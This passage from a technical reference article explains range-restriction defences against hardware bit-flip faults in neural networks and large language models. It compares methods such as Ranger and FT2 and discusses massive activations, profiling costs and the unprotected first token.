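The label check catches errors that a range check on activations misses. If a 0 becomes 2, the label changes and the controller substitutes 0.5. If a 30 shrinks to almost 0, the controller substitutes 8, which reduces the error from 30 to 22. But the last range has no upper end. Flipping the second exponent bit of a 10 gives 1.8 × 10^20 (calculated for this reference), which keeps the same label and passes through. An ordinary activation bound would stop the resulting outlier, so the two methods complement each other.

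In simulations, RangeGuard repaired every fault confined to 32 neighbouring bits. A conventional design modelled on HBM3, a type of stacked memory used with AI processors, repaired only 0.003% of them but detected nearly all the rest. Ko and colleagues also measured accuracy at different bit error rates (the share of all bits that flip). Without protection, ResNet-50 began to fail at about 10^−8 and two Llama language models at about 10^−10. With RangeGuard, ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their normal accuracy up to 10^−7, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 10^−6.

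RangeGuard needs no extra memory, and it slowed a simulated graphics processor by 0.008%. Its main drawback is that it either ignores a single flipped bit or substitutes an approximate value, whereas a conventional code restores the bit exactly. The controller can switch to a conventional code for data that must be exact. Like other memory codes, RangeGuard cannot detect a wrong result from the arithmetic units.

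### Range restriction compared with other software methods

*Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* concludes that range restriction consistently outperforms other software protections. It compares Ranger and the retrained Adaptive Clipper with the cap of 6 discussed earlier, a median filter that replaces each value with the median of three neighbours, and a scheme that computes every neuron three times and takes a majority vote.

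The table gives the accuracy lost to faults, as a percentage of each version's fault-free accuracy. The weight columns are for single flips of the top exponent bit. The activation columns are for the highest error rate tested, with many values corrupted at once in a pattern that imitates a defective processor core.

| Network | Weights: no protection | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper | Activations: no protection | Ranger | Triple computation |
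|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 39.06 | 11.22 | 9.75 | 28.49 | 6.86 | 23.09 |
| MnasNet | 47.91 | 38.93 | 41.64 | 51.75 | 52.94 | 40.11 |
| MobileNetV2 | 16.68 | 16.63 | 7.44 | 24.35 | 20.26 | 11.85 |
| ResNet18 | 39.53 | 24.76 | 24.22 | 18.92 | 9.78 | 11.89 |
| SqueezeNet | 42.12 | 24.73 | 20.64 | 37.94 | 13.10 | 37.36 |

The results vary more across networks and fault types than that conclusion suggests. Ranger made almost no difference to weight faults in MobileNetV2, whose activation functions already had a cap of 6, and it slightly increased the loss from activation faults in MnasNet. The paper's headline figure, a 58.23% increase in weight faults without any effect on the output, comes from Adaptive Clipper on LeNet5, the smallest network. The median filter did better than either range method on weight faults in ResNet18, with a loss of 15.46%.

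Triple computation eliminated the loss from weight faults, because the paper assumes each copy has its own weights. It helped less against activation faults in some networks, perhaps because a defective core can corrupt more than one copy.

The main argument for range restriction is its low overhead. Triple computation adds about 200% to the running time, while by the paper's estimates Ranger adds 0.65% to 7.54% and Adaptive Clipper adds 0.29% to 3.52%. Ranger also needs no retraining. The median filter does, and three of the five networks never reached an acceptable accuracy with it. MnasNet's accuracy, for example, fell from 83.00% to 35.40% before any fault occurred.

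## Bounds for large language models

Profiling a language model is harder than profiling a steering network, which requires only road images. A language model accepts almost any text, its developer may not have published the training data, and it generates an answer one token at a time, so each profiling input requires many runs of the network. Even without faults, language models also produce a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. A bound must be wide enough to include these, which makes it loose for the other activations.

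In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured some of these difficulties and designed a protection that needs no profiling in advance. They tested seven models released between 2021 and 2024, with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and one set of maths problems. They counted a fault as silent data corruption (SDC) only if it made the answer wrong, so a correct answer worded differently did not count.

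### Profiling time and unsuitable data

Profiling with 20% of the training data, as Ranger does, took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100, depending on the model and the task. Profiling VGG16 had taken about an hour. On the newer H100, the longest profile still took 36.7 hours.

Profiling fewer inputs would be faster. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded the largest activation in recent open models on 5,000 texts, most of them about 4,000 tokens long. For four of the models they repeated the measurement five times with 1,000 texts, and the standard deviation of the maximum was at most 10.1% of its average. A thousand texts therefore seem enough to find the right order of magnitude, but not enough to make healthy exceedances rare. If a model has 128 protected layers with two bounds each, the formula for a sample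 maximum allows up to 0.26 exceedances per healthy input after 1,000 profiled inputs. Sun, Zhu and colleagues used 26,000 inputs for one set of questions, which would lower that limit to 0.01 (both limits calculated for this reference).

If no suitable data exist, a designer might take the bounds from another dataset. Sun, Zhu and colleagues measured bounds for the model OPT-6.7B on chatbot prompts, tweets, programming problems and translations, then applied them while the model answered questions from SQuAD 2.0. In these fault-free runs, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81%.

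This test used only 50 questions, all of which the unprotected model answered correctly. One wrong answer would be a drop of 2%, so the reported drops must be averages of some kind, perhaps over repeated runs. If the bounds caused one wrong answer in 50, the true rate of such errors could be between 0.05% and 10.6% (95% confidence, calculated for this reference).

If the reported drops are roughly right, though, such bounds do more harm than good. Without protection, a single bit flip in this model made the answer wrong 2.62% of the time. Even if the bounds prevented all of these errors, they would make up for a loss of 1.09 points only if faults occurred in more than two in five inferences (calculated for this reference).

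### A few enormous activations

Researchers call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for the same token. Chen, Tian and colleagues found such activations in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison. The largest activation was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 13,248 in Qwen2.5-7B and 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks, but the differences between families were much greater. A bound measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the right bound for another.

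Most of these peaks occurred in the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output. A bound of 13,248 on this total would let many errors pass. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.1 into about 6,550, which is within the bound. In bfloat16, the same flip produces a far larger number, which the bound would catch. But clamping that number to the bound would leave 13,248 where the correct value might be 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token, so the next normalisation would divide them by about 221, nearly erasing the token's other information (both examples calculated for this reference).

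Bounds on the individual blocks' outputs can be much tighter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add the massive values to the running total and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly the opposite values. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels (positions in the list of activations that represents a token). *SignRot* (2026) similarly reports massive outliers in only two to six layers, and in at most about three tokens per text, for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

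Massive activations are also fairly predictable. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, over 98% of all possible tokens produced them when placed at the start of a text. In OLMo-1B, according to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), the same nine weights caused the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. Almost any profile will therefore include some massive activations, but it may miss others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that in LLaMA2-70B, massive activations also appear at some numerals but not at others.

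A range check may not detect a fault that creates or removes a massive activation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models and found that a single input channel of one feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. An error in that channel could presumably switch them on or off while all later values stay within their usual ranges.

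### What happens when a bound removes them

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with their average over other texts. They then measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. These are some of their results on Wikipedia articles:

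| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B became useless without their massive activations, while OPT-6.7B did not need them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models need them. Since replacing the massive activations with their average worked as well as keeping the original values, a clamp that trims one by a few percent is probably harmless.

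A percentile bound could do serious damage, however. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 activations each, three tokens might have four massive activations apiece. These 12 values make up 0.0003% of the total, so a bound at the 99.9th percentile of values would reduce them all to an ordinary size (calculated for this reference).

Newer designs can depend on these values too. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that use ordinary attention in only some layers and a form that needs less computation in the rest. Deleting the four largest values before each ordinary attention layer reduced average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to the intact models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed one channel from each of two models. LLaDA-8B, which had one dominant channel, then produced only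 repetitive loops, while Llama-3.1-8B, whose five largest channels were similar in size, lost little accuracy.

Clipping can even improve a model's predictions. In *SASQ* (2025), a method for compressing models, clamping activations to trained limits lowered the perplexity of two early Llama models. Unlike profiling, the training adjusted those limits to keep predictions accurate.

Developers can also reduce massive activations when they train a model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was 3,818. Adding a normalisation after each block lowered this to 520 and slightly improved the perplexity. Gates on the attention output nearly eliminated the massive activations. Qwen3.5 has such gates, which may explain its low peaks. However, when *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate channel for their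 answer, the massive activations reappeared there.

### One outlier in OPT-125M

An outlier does not have to be massive to loosen a bound. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) recorded the inputs to one layer of OPT-125M, a small model with 768 channels. Channel 706 reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

A single upper bound for this layer has to be at least 6, which is 30 times the neighbouring channels' usual limit of 0.2. In float16, flipping the third exponent bit turns 0.1 into 1.6, which is eight times that limit but still within the layer's bound, so it remains unchanged. If the top exponent bit flips instead, the layer's bound reduces the resulting 6,550 to 6, while a separate bound for the channel would reduce it to 0.2 (calculated for this reference). Separate bounds for each channel solve the problem but require storing 768 pairs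 of numbers instead of one.

Liu and Chen were concerned with weight errors. Such an error changes the output by its size times the activation, so the same error has about 30 times as much effect in channel 706 as in its neighbours. They therefore rotate the activations, which mixes the channels, and rotate the weights to match, so that the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. Spreading the 6 evenly over 768 channels would reduce it to 6/√768, or about 0.22 per channel (calculated for this reference). Rotation might also permit a tighter bound for the whole layer, but Liu and Chen tested it only against weight faults. In four models, rotation increased the time to process a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time for each later token by 0.5% to 9.8%.

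### How FT2 obtains its bounds

FT2 measures the bounds anew for every prompt. To generate the first token of an answer, a language model processes the entire prompt, and it keeps the key and value vectors that attention will need again in a store called the KV cache. For each later token, it processes only the newest token and reads the rest from the cache. FT2 works as follows:

1. Before the model goes into use, select the critical layers by a rule based on the model's design.
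2. While the model generates the first token, record the smallest and largest output of each critical layer. Replace any "not a number" with zero, but clamp nothing.
3. Double both limits, so that a range of −4 to 6 becomes −8 to 12.
4. While the model generates the remaining tokens, clamp each critical layer's output to the doubled range and continue to replace "not a number" with zero.

The method relies on the prompt and the answer producing similar activations. The prompt also contains the first token of the text, where massive activations nearly always occur, so the recorded ranges should be wide enough to include them.

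Doubling the recorded ranges is essential. When Sun, Zhu and colleagues used the ranges without widening them, Qwen2-7B gave more wrong answers to maths problems than it did with no protection, because the clamps altered healthy values. Ranges recorded from so little data are likely to be too narrow. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the model processes another 179 while answering. If all these tokens were alike, a layer's largest activation would occur during the answer 64% of the time (calculated for this reference), and the model has many layers in which this can happen.

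Widening the ranges by a factor of 1.25 already reduced the SDC rate sharply, and factors up to 2.5 worked about equally well. Sun, Zhu and colleagues chose 2 because it is easy to compute. Doubling the ranges weakens protection only slightly, since the only additional errors that pass are less than twice as large as a value the layer has just produced.

### Which layers need a clamp

FT2 treats a linear layer as critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. *Global Clipper*, by Syed and colleagues, and MaxiMals, another range-restriction method for vision transformers, clamp only some of the critical layers, and Ranger clamps none.

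| Linear layer | What follows it | Critical? | Clamped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Scaled attention scores | No | – |
| Value | Weighted average | Yes | Global Clipper, FT2 |
| Attention output | Residual addition | Yes | Global Clipper, MaxiMals, FT2 |
| First feed-forward layer, or "gate" | Activation function | No | – |
| "Up" layer | Multiplication by the gate | Yes | FT2 |
| Last feed-forward layer, or "down" | Residual addition | Yes | MaxiMals, FT2 |

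The gate, up and down layers are part of a newer feed-forward design, which Llama and Qwen models use. The rule reasonably does not count normalisation as a scaling operation, since normalisation limits a large error only by shrinking the token's other activations.

To test the rule on GPT-J-6B, Sun, Zhu and colleagues protected all but one type of linear layer and injected faults into all the linear layers. The SDC rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when the unprotected type was the query, key or first feed-forward layers, and 0.75% to 1.82% when it was one of the three critical types.

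They give two reasons for the difference. One is that scaling and activation functions shrink large errors before the next clamp. This reason is convincing for attention scores but less so for activation functions, since ReLU and its smooth variants remove large negative errors but let large positive ones through.

The other reason is the number format. The non-critical layers produce many values between 1 and 2 in magnitude. Flipping the top exponent bit turns these into "not a number". The program can detect this and replace it with zero, and the residual connection still carries the token's earlier information. Critical layers mostly produce values closer to zero, which the same flip turns into huge numbers.

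### Why FT2 clamps instead of zeroing

Zeroing worked better than clamping for weight faults in image classifiers, but FT2 clamps because healthy language models produce some large values. In an early block of Vicuna-7B, most outputs of the down layer were close to zero, but a few were in the thousands. The perplexities that Owen and colleagues measured suggest that zeroing one of these large values for slightly exceeding its bound could do a lot of damage.

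In such a layer, clamping corrects ordinary values poorly. If the recorded maximum is 2,000, a faulty value that should be near 0 ends up at 4,000. Only a few layers have ranges this wide, so the effect on the average SDC rate is probably small. One could use a separate, tighter range for tokens without massive activations, but the program would need to identify those tokens reliably.

### Results with and without profiling

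Sun, Zhu and colleagues injected one fault per answer into the outputs of the linear layers. They flipped one random bit, two random bits or one exponent bit, and ran more than 11 million experiments in total. These are the average SDC rates:

| Method | SDC rate |
|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
| FT2 | 0.25% |
| FT2 with bounds from offline profiling | 0.204% |

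FT2 reduced the SDC rate by 92.92% on average, which implies a rate of about 3.5% without protection (calculated for this reference). It increased running time by 3.42% on average and 8.91% in the worst case.

The choice of layers mattered far more than the source of the bounds. Profiling in advance, which can take days, improved FT2's rate by only 0.046 points. MaxiMals did poorly on the Llama 2 and Qwen2 models because it leaves their up layers unprotected. Sun, Zhu and colleagues had to write their own versions of the three competing methods, so the originals might perform somewhat differently.

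The experiments provide less evidence about whether clamping spoils answers when there is no fault. For each dataset, Sun, Zhu and colleagues chose 50 inputs that all the models answered correctly and injected 500 faults per input. If clamping healthy values had spoiled one of the 50 answers, nearly all 500 runs for that input would have counted as SDC, raising the rate for that model and dataset by about 2 points. The low averages suggest that this hardly ever happened. But even if none of the 50 answers was spoiled, the true rate of spoiled answers could be as high as 5.8% (95% confidence, calculated for this reference).

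FT2 would be worthwhile on ordinary hardware only if the rate were far lower than that. The slowest answers took 6.4 seconds. At one fault every 1.5 hours, the high estimate used earlier, a fault would occur during one in 844 of these answers, and FT2 would prevent one wrong answer for about every 26,000 answers generated. If its clamps spoiled healthy answers more often than that, FT2 would increase the total number of wrong answers (calculated for this reference).

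FT2 also covers only some hardware faults. In the instruction-level tests by Chai and colleagues, 21.7% of runs with a single fault behaved abnormally. Many of these runs ended in a crash or another visible failure, which clamping a layer's output may not prevent. FT2 also doesn't cover faults in stored weights, because it assumes that error correction repairs them. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that at low error rates, these faults mostly led to fluent answers with faulty reasoning, which a reader could easily take for the model's ordinary mistakes.

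### The unprotected first token

FT2 has no bounds until the model has generated the first token. Sun, Zhu and colleagues argue that this gap is acceptable because few faults would occur during it, since the first token took only 0.59% to 8.33% of the total time in their tests. When they injected faults only at this stage in OPT-6.7B and replaced any "not a number" with zero, at most 0.41% of answers became wrong. They add that the first token is often an unimportant word such as "the", and that a fault during this stage would seriously distort the bounds of only one layer.

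Huang and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in 2026. They divided the processing of the prompt into two stages, one for the context and one for the last prompt token, which directly produces the first token of the answer. These are the average accuracies of three models, in percent, with one computation fault per run:

| Task | No fault | Fault in context | Fault in first token | Fault in later token |
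|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| Science questions, multiple choice (ARC) | 76.31 | 75.73 | 73.41 | 76.22 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.97 | 60.47 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |

In the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, the first token is the answer, so FT2's clamps would start too late to protect it. A fault in the first token also did more harm than a later one in the maths and programming tasks, though for maths the difference was only half a point.

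The two studies are easier to reconcile for long answers. In the programming task, a fault in the first token reduced accuracy by 3.95 points, about nine times the 0.44 points lost to a later fault. If the first token takes 2% of the running time and faults strike evenly over time, first-token faults contribute 0.08 points to the average loss per fault and later ones 0.43 (calculated for this reference). Most of the loss then comes from faults that occur while FT2 is active. First-token faults contribute more when a model reads a long document and gives a short answer, because processing the prompt takes a much larger share of the time.

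A fault in the context can also corrupt the KV cache, and the model then reads the wrong values for every later token. FT2's clamps do not repair the cache, although they may limit some of the resulting errors.

Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and starting again if the two results differ. This detected 82.20% of the harmful faults in the context and first-token stages and added 3.37% to the time until the first token appeared. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both attempts produced the same wrong token. Bounds measured in advance would also cover these stages. A small profile with a generous margin might be enough, since FT2's results depended little on the exact width of its ranges.
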